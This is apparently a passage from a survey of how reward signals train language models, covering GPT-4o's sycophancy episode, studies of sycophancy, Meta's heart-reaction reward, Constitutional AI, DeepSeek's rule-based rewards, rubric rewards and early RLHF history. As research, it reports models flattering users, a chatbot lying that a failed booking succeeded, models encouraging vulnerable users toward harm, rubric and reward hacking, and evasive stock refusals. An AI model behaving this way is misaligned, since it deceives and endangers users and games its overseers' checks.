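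The weights of such signals can matter more than the signals themselves. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.2 on user approval and 1 on everything else, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 on user approval and 0.7 on everything else. If user approval makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.72. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

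### What the tests had shown

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests of the model generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

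The A/B test was a weak check on this update because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same data that had just become a reward. If a model learns to win approval with flattery, its ratings go up in the test as well. Gao and colleagues could detect overoptimisation only because they had a second, independent score.

OpenAI is more tentative about the cause than about the events. It states as fact that it added the new signal and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It only believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither post describes a version trained without the thumbs data, which would have separated the effect of that data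 from that of the other changes. The first post's statement about short-term feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence in the second post supports.

The company announced that problems with personality, reliability or deception could from then on block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It promised tests for sycophancy, an opt-in trial phase, and public notice of small updates. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several default personalities, since one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. Offering several personalities is a modest step towards Cobot's separate policies.

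### Why approval rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. A model trained on approval receives the same reward however it gets that approval, so training rewards agreement whenever raters enjoy it or can't tell that the agreeable answer is wrong.

The researchers tested five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

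| What the user did | How the assistants responded |
|---|---|
| Claimed to like a poem, argument or solution, or to have written it | More positive feedback on the same text |
| Questioned a correct answer | Frequent apologies and some switches to a wrong answer; Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions |
| Tentatively suggested a wrong answer | Accuracy fell by up to 27% (Llama 2) |
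| Credited a famous poem to the wrong poet | Often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked |

To test whether human judgments encourage this, the researchers used 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. It was right 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

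Another test used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated one, and the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed and a truthful answer that didn't. The agreeable answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare correction gave no reasons, while the agreeable answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the agreeable answer. For the hardest misconceptions, the agreeable answer still scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time.

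People made mistakes similar to the reward model's. Five crowd-workers judged each pair of responses without internet access. They tended to choose the response that corrected the misconception and explained why, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels from the same kind of people would therefore not have fixed the reward model.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made the assistant adopt users' wrong answers and misattributions less often. It would have improved more if the reward model had first been given a request for truthful answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions increased. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so human preferences cannot be the only source. The reward model's main failing was that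 it did not penalise sycophancy enough to remove it.

### Judging one's own conversation

The crowd-workers in the misconception test were judging somebody else's mistake, but users who press thumbs-up are often judging answers about their own beliefs, work or behaviour, and may have wanted a particular reply.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how sycophancy affects users' ratings. They asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Each person got either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

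Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, so a person who became more confident was not necessarily wrong. But a companion experiment with 804 people used invented users whom a large online community had judged to be in the wrong. Participants who read a sycophantic answer again rated it about 9% higher and thought the user was more in the right. The results cast serious doubt on immediate ratings as a measure of good advice. They don't show how often people would have pressed a thumbs-up button, since the researchers asked everyone for a rating.

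Models from other companies have the same problem. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Science* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

### The case for users' ratings

Paid labellers' judgments are limited because they follow guidelines that researchers wrote and assess responses to other people's requests. For example, a labeller can see that a cover letter is polished but can't tell whether it accurately describes the applicant who asked for it. Users rate responses to their own requests while using the product, and their ratings cost the developer almost nothing. OpenAI also finds thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong.

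In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) make this case from experience with Meta's chatbot, whose users can hold a finger on an answer to give it a heart, called a Love Reaction. The researchers chose this signal after comparing how well several kinds of feedback predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of answers with a heart on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who already like a product are more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

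The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the chance that a user would give an answer a heart. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so they raised the share to one in ten in the training data. They labelled answers without a heart 0, much as Cobot's program had treated silence.

Developers could still use the predictions to estimate users' reactions to a new version before releasing it. Across ten successive versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts among real users. However, the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for properly refusing a harmful request.

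### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The reward combined helpfulness and safety scores, based on paid annotators' judgments, with the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart. The three versions differed only in how much weight the reward gave to hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

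| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose by 28%, from 1 to about 1.3 per 1,000 answers, and increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The other 998 or so answers in every 1,000 received no heart, so there was no sign of whether the users who got them preferred the new tone.

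Hearts had predicted that people would come back to the chatbot. But people also often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and in one exchange did so repeatedly while the user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

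Han and colleagues report more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which fits the results for the smaller weight better than those for the larger one. Their experiment supports using users' ratings as one lightly weighted part of the reward, alongside other judgments. It also fills a gap in OpenAI's account. The three versions in the experiment differed only in the weight on user feedback, so that weight must have caused the changes in tone and behaviour.

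### The vulnerable minority

An average rating can hide what happens to a few users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to do the harmful thing.

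Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If each user gives +1 for the reply they favour and −1 for the other, sensible advice for everyone earns 0.96 on average, while encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 1. With paid labellers, a model has less opportunity to tailor its answers to the rater, because it usually knows nothing about the person who will judge them. Anthropic's early labellers were an exception, since they rated conversations they were having themselves.

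In another setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. When the researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of their trips. In the therapy setting, adding examples of safe behaviour had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

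Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and none when only 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable. A company could run such tests and miss the problem. The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, and they admit that some were unrealistic. The experiments show what a model will learn if such users exist, but not how many real people would reward harmful advice.

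*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for any that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe distortion of reality, the most common severe problem, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also did not reliably discourage such behaviour.

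These users did not choose at random between risky and safe answers, so the higher ratings could partly reflect who has such conversations. Timing probably also explains part of the difference. Some people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then returned to say "it wasn't me" and that they regretted it. A thumbs-up on the draft would have come before they sent it and regretted it.

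### Where sycophancy enters

Recent work has questioned how much of a model's sycophancy comes from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After the models had learned to imitate good answers, but before preference training, their scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

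*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 versions of models from five families. It found that models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did so. In Yang's similar test, the text-prediction models gave in more often than the later versions. Text-prediction models are hard to test this way because they often invent new questions instead of replying, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies suggest that the habit of giving in is in place before training on preferences begins.

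Human approval could still be an earlier source. Models often imitate answers from existing assistants, as OpenAI says of its own training, and those assistants may have learned to flatter from people's ratings. Yang's three models also learned from fixed comparisons through DPO or a related method, which is quite different from rewarding a model when the person it is talking to gives a thumbs-up. GPT-4o was already a finished assistant in April 2025, so something in the update must have caused its sudden change. The cause could include new examples to imitate as well as the thumbs data.

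## Rewards from models, rubrics and automatic checks

The users who rated GPT-4o's answers judged them one at a time, without being told what to look for. Developers can instead ask people to write down what makes an answer good, then have a language model or an ordinary program apply that standard to millions of answers. The people who write the standard may never see most of those answers.

### Principles instead of labels

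In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried this to make an assistant less harmful. An earlier assistant had learned to give stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to awkward requests, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. The researchers also noted that nobody can read and summarise tens of thousands of labels, so it is hard to tell from them what a model is being trained to do. They replaced the harmlessness labels with 16 written principles. One of these is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

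Training had two stages. The first started with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it would help with almost anything. When someone asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The program then asked the model to criticise its reply against a randomly chosen principle, and the model wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the reply, it advised against hacking. The program repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, and a new model learned to imitate the rewritten replies along with ordinary helpful answers.

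The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. Large models did about as well when asked directly for a better reply, without the criticism step. The researchers kept that step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then answered a multiple-choice question about which answer better satisfied a randomly chosen principle. Its probabilities for the two options became the label. If it gave answer A a probability of 0.7, for example, the Bradley-Terry loss was lowest when A's score was log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 above B's. Rounding these probabilities to 0 or 1 gave much worse results.

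Rounding was also a problem when the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose. After reasoning, it usually gave one option a probability close to 1, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which kept the target difference between the two scores to at most 0.41.

### What people still labelled

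People still provided all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, while the feedback model provided the 182,831 for harmlessness. The researchers trained a single preference model on both sets, then ran reinforcement learning as usual. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and recommend that a wider group of people revise them.

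Crowdworkers evaluated the assistants by talking to two models at once and choosing between their replies. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained entirely on human labels, and they were almost never evasive.

These results do not show that a model labels better than people do, because the rival assistant had learned a different standard from the one used in the test. The researchers told the evaluators to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, but the crowdworkers whose labels had trained the rival assistant had received no such instruction. The experiment does show that a standard is easier to change when a model applies it. The researchers could edit a written principle and have the model label everything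 again, whereas changing the crowdworkers' instructions would have meant collecting new labels from people.

The trained preference model could still be overoptimised. After too much training, the assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of its refusals, telling people they were valued and cared for. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

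### Letting a program check the answer

Fixed rules can score some answers without a judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards from such rules. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program gave it 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. Another reward encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer.

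DeepSeek's algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation*, generates 16 answers to each question and compares each one with the rest of the group. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of only 0 and 1, this gives:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
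| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A correct answer therefore counts for less as the model improves, much as a good animal trainer gives less praise for the same behavior as the animal improves. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. People had written the problems and the reference answers, but no one had judged the model's answers or shown it how to reason.

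DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, such models are open to reward hacking during long training runs, and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. Rule-based rewards also have weaknesses. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. For thousands of competition programming problems whose official tests were not public, it used a language model to write programs that generated new tests. It kept the tests that correct solutions passed and that exposed mistakes in wrong solutions.

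R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and often mixed languages. In training the later model, R1, DeepSeek expressed the preference for one language as a simple formula, adding a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward slightly lowered coding results, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the text easier to read.

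### Rewarding the answer or each step

*Outcome supervision* rewards only the final result, whereas *process supervision* rewards each step of the reasoning. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A program that checks only the final answer gives this full marks, but process supervision would penalise the crossing out.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution, with outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the final result. For process supervision, people marked individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and a reward model learned to predict their marks. The best reward model, trained on 800,000 such labels, selected a correct solution from a language model's attempts for 78% of a representative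 sample of test problems. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), process supervision improved performance by about 8% over outcome supervision.

This is good evidence that labelling individual steps produces a better reward model, but it costs far more than checking final answers against a key. The experiment also used the reward model to select solutions, which is a less demanding test than thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning. For its reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for both steps and final answers. It wanted R1-Zero to find its own ways of reasoning, unconstrained by human examples. Rewarding correct final answers can reinforce a method that no labeller would have thought of, but also one that worked by luck.

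### Judges that write before they score

For requests without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, DeepSeek still used learned reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, another of its language models. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote its own answer to the prompt, then compared both candidates with it, listed their mistakes and omissions, and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average verdict and made sure the preferred answers were about as long as the rejected ones overall. It trained a second reward model to recognise unsafe answers, using 106,000 prompts with labelled responses.

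DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. Over that stage, R1's score rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on ArenaHard, two tests of open-ended answers. Its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The stage also included rule-based rewards, so the reward models may not account for all of these gains. A language model graded both open-ended tests, and some of the improvement may come from R1 learning to write answers that such models score highly. R1 also did well with human judges. In January 2025 it shared first place, after a correction for style, on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers.

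DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps because more training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while the model's results in programming contests fell.

DeepSeek turned the judge's written verdicts into training data for a reward model that produces only a number. A *generative reward model* instead writes out its judgment each time, and a program extracts the score from the text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) explains that such a model can also judge the same answer several times and combine the results. If five judgments score an answer 7, 8, 7, 2 and 6 out of 10, the average is 6. If a second model identifies the 2 as a poor judgment and discards it, the average rises to 7. Repeated judging uses more computing power but requires no new labels.

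Human preferences can still be used to train such a judge. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one that compares two answers. According to *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025), the judge reasons about criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness before choosing, and gets a reward if its choice agrees with people's. People's comparisons therefore serve as the correct answers for an automatic check. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) applies written judgment to the individual steps of a solution, and its judge can spend longer checking difficult solutions. But a written explanation doesn't guarantee a sound verdict, as the inaccurate criticisms in the Constitutional AI experiment showed.

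### Scoring answers with a rubric

A constitution contains general principles for every conversation. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models at Scale AI. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

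The automatic check of a mathematical answer is the special case with a single criterion.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies the weights from their experiments to two invented answers. The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall. Answer A recommends the full 780 mEq but warns about the risk, and answer B briefly recommends 150 mEq and explains why.

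| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows each step, then adjusts the dose for safety | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the severity of the acidity | 0.3 | Yes | No |
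| Mentions the risk of correcting too quickly | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The answer with the dangerous dose gets the higher reward because, in a weighted sum, several minor strengths can outweigh one serious mistake. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the judge mark an answer down heavily for a dangerous dose. This version did best overall, though it is harder to see how the judge arrives at a score.

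### What rubrics added

The researchers trained a language model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer without help | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
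| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement over unaided ratings came from giving the judge a reference answer. Rubrics written without one did hardly any better than unaided ratings, so someone still had to supply medical knowledge. A model could turn a reference answer into a rubric about as useful as one written by people. The exact weights of the rubric items mattered little. In another test, removing the importance labels even raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

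HealthBench itself uses rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o mini judged answers in both training and testing, so the trained models may have learned some of that judge's quirks. The results on GPQA-Diamond are more reassuring, because it consists of multiple-choice science questions and the choice of judge hardly affects scores. Training with rubrics also beat training with unaided ratings there, by a relative 7%.

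Rubrics can also cover what automatic checks miss. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions even when the final answer is right. It also reports that combining automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than either alone.

### How models exploit their graders

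The bicarbonate example shows a flaw that training can exploit. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a grader with a rubric preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but much wordier and less accurate.

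About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a particular medical fact. A model could satisfy more of these by writing more, and few criteria penalised irrelevant or false statements. A model could also earn credit for safety advice with a stock line about consulting a doctor. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mentions models that misled graders by adding long evaluations of their own work.

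*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as

true quality + bias + random error.

A grader's score can be treated as the sum of an answer's quality and the grader's bias, which might favour long or flattering answers, for example. In this account, hacking means that training increasingly raises the bias part of the score instead of the quality part. The two are hard to separate in practice because the grader outputs only the total.

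Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose ignoring a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model never has a fixed target to exploit. All answers to the same prompt are still scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. Ignoring between 30% and 50% of the criteria worked best, and the reward stayed close to that of ordinary training. But this method can't add a criterion the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false statements. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore proposes repairing the rubrics before training begins.

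Laboratories also look for reward hacking in finished models. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, lists investigations of reward hacking as part of its alignment assessment.

### Do better reward models give better training?

Testing a reward model by training a language model with it is expensive, so researchers use benchmarks. These contain answers of known quality and measure how often the reward model scores the better ones higher. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, predicted training results poorly as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training.

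*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models' scores on a new benchmark with their results in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning with PPO. Beyond a certain point, a higher benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO results. Six of the reward models came from the same family as the language model being trained and had learned from similar prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but the language models trained with them by PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on other tests.

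Some reward models from a different family, or trained on different prompts, scored high on the benchmark and did well in best-of-n sampling but fell behind in PPO. A reward model's performance on a benchmark's fixed answers may not predict how it will judge the new answers generated during training. A developer can use a benchmark to weed out poor reward models, but still has to try the remaining ones in training.

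### How much still depends on human preferences

No laboratory appears to have published a 2026 figure for how much of its training depends on human preferences. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that its models' training data may include users' feedback, but this does not show how much of that feedback is used as a reward.

Even with full records, the share would depend on what one counts. Somewhat under half of the prompts in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for R1 were general requests without a checkable answer. But training used reward models for these requests in less than a quarter of the final stage's steps, and an earlier stage didn't use them. DeepSeek-V3 made the comparisons used to train the helpfulness reward model, so by a strict count, people's direct choices contributed nothing to that reward. However, people wrote the instructions V3 followed when judging, and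 human annotators rewrote and checked examples of reasoning that R1 learned to imitate before reinforcement learning began.

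## Which early ideas returned later, and by what route

TAMER learned a model of its trainer's approval nine years before the Atari experiments of 2017, and Cobot collected rewards from hundreds of people long before ChatGPT had a thumbs-up button. These dates alone don't show that modern RLHF grew out of interactive shaping. Later researchers may have taken an idea from the earlier work, in which case there should be evidence in their citations, their methods or the people they worked with. They may instead have rediscovered it in their own experiments, or the two ideas may only look alike.

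For the papers that led to chat assistants, the evidence of influence is strong for preference-based reinforcement learning and weak for interactive shaping.

### What the later papers cite

Christiano and colleagues were open about their sources. They write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as APRIL and a 2014 paper by Akrour's group, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They also explain what they changed. Akrour's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while theirs had dozens. Akrour's experts judged whole runs, whereas their own judges saw short clips. They therefore collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. (They also describe Akrour's features as hand-coded, which is a little unfair to APRIL, whose program built its own.)

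"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives interactive shaping much less credit. It cites TAMER and COACH as experiments with real human feedback but describes their algorithms as less similar to its own. COACH learns only while a person is giving feedback, which the paper calls infeasible for an Atari agent that needs thousands of hours of practice. The paper acknowledges that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings.

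| Paper | Early work it credits | Early work missing from its references |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Akrour and Wilson as models; TAMER and COACH as less similar | Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen, Advise |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | Sophie's Kitchen, TAMER, Advise, COACH, Akrour, Fürnkranz | Cobot, Wilson |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | A "long history of work", with no names | Cobot, TAMER, COACH, Akrour, Wilson |
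| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing on RLHF before 2017 | Cobot, TAMER, COACH, Akrour |

Leike and colleagues discuss the early work at the greatest length. They sort it by what the person's feedback is about: actions in Advise, values in TAMER, advantages in COACH, and preferences in the work of Akrour and Fürnkranz.

Papers stop citing the early researchers once the method moves to language models. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that researchers originally developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and cite papers from 2017 and 2018. This history is wrong, since the 2017 paper presented its method as an extension of Akrour's. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both InstructGPT and the 2017 paper, so they knew about the earlier work. The omission probably reflects the habit of citing only the nearest predecessor.

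An idea can therefore influence a paper that doesn't cite it. Akrour's approach reached InstructGPT through the 2017 paper, whether or not anyone mentioned him. Researchers also often cite work to explain why they did something else, so a citation doesn't prove influence.

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation from the penalised reward that Ziegler's team had used. Like COACH, it adjusts the policy without a separate reward model, but it was not derived from COACH.

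### People who worked on several projects

The shaping projects had several authors in common. Peter Stone worked on Cobot, TAMER, Deep TAMER and the regret model. Charles Isbell of Cobot and Andrea Thomaz of Sophie's Kitchen both worked on Advise. Robert Loftin, who had studied what trainers mean when they give no feedback, and Mark Ho, who had studied how people train virtual dogs, helped develop COACH. In the work on preferences, Akrour and Fürnkranz came from separate groups but wrote a survey together in 2017.

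Christiano worked on a series of projects that led to chat assistants: the 2017 paper, both of OpenAI's summarisation projects and InstructGPT. But nobody who wrote the 2017 paper, Ziegler's paper or the InstructGPT paper had worked on Cobot, Sophie's Kitchen, TAMER, Advise or COACH.

Bradley Knox is the clearest link between the two groups. He moved from TAMER to the regret model in 2022, and a year later worked with Rafailov on contrastive preference learning. Interactive shaping has therefore influenced RLHF research through him, but only after InstructGPT appeared.

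Two systems with an author in common also don't necessarily share ideas. Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER, yet TAMER made the opposite choice on two important questions. It ignored silence, which Cobot had counted as 0, and it did not add up human rewards over time.

### A learned model of human reward

TAMER and the 2017 method both learn to predict people's judgments, but TAMER takes the action with the highest prediction, whereas the 2017 agents practised on their own against the predictions for millions of steps. Christiano and colleagues estimate that a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed by a factor of about 1,000. Akrour's robots had already practised this way in 2011, trying dozens of policies against a learned utility between demonstrations, and modern RLHF got the idea directly from that work.

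Knox and Stone had come close to the same method in 2014, when they trained new agents on saved reward models. Their far-sighted agents did much better in the maze once the task no longer ended at the goal.

Christiano and colleagues also removed the endings from their tasks, and they cite a 2013 paper by Knox and Stone on learning non-myopically from human reward. But their stated reason was to keep the endings from giving the agent clues, not to stop it going round in circles, so they seem to have reached the same remedy independently.

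### Feedback as an advantage

The term "advantage" is common in modern RLHF, but it rarely comes from COACH. The Atari agents of 2017 learned with the advantage actor-critic algorithm, and Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on estimating advantages. These systems calculate advantages from a reward model's scores, whereas COACH treats the person's feedback as the advantage itself. The two approaches resemble each other because both descend from ordinary actor-critic methods, as do the advantages in DeepSeek's algorithm.

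The regret model is a more genuine return of the idea, but it shares authors with TAMER and, like TAMER, assumes that a person's opinion of a step does not depend on how the agent currently behaves.

### Standards that shift during training

The designers of both Cobot and COACH had found that people's standards shift. Ziegler and colleagues had a related problem when their labellers' ratings drifted. They report it in an appendix, as one of several practical difficulties with ratings, and cite no earlier work on it.

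Ziegler's team seems to have rediscovered the shifting standard. Christiano, a member of the team, had cited COACH two years earlier, so the team could have known about the earlier finding, but its evidence came from its own labellers. It also chose a different remedy, switching to comparisons, whereas COACH's designers had built the shifting standard into their algorithm.

Leike and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly cite Thomaz and Breazeal and the COACH paper for the claim that people are generally poor at training agents with numerical rewards, because they reward hints of progress and their feedback depends on the agent's current policy.

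They conclude that algorithms should eventually learn how each person gives feedback, but they note that an algorithm that cannot yet interpret any feedback has nothing to learn from. They suggest starting with well-understood kinds, such as demonstrations and preferences, and building up from there. They don't cite Loftin's I-SABL, which had already inferred trainers' habits during training, on a small scale, in 2014.

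### Wanting to guide as well as judge

Thomaz and Breazeal gave Sophie's players a separate button for guidance, and later projects also let people say more than "better" or "worse". InstructGPT's labellers wrote example answers before anyone compared answers. Ouyang and colleagues say that comparisons may not be the most efficient kind of feedback, and suggest that labellers could edit answers or criticise them in writing.

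Ziegler and colleagues made a similar suggestion, to ask labellers to describe a problem in a summary or correct it, but for a different reason. When every summary has some flaw, labellers have to decide which flaw is worst, and honest people disagree about that. They may agree more easily that a particular flaw exists.

Neither paper cites Sophie's Kitchen, which addressed a different problem. Thomaz and Breazeal wanted to stop hints from corrupting the reward, whereas the language researchers wanted more information or more agreement from each label. The language researchers also collected corrections after the model had acted, while people in Sophie's Kitchen gave guidance before the agent acted.

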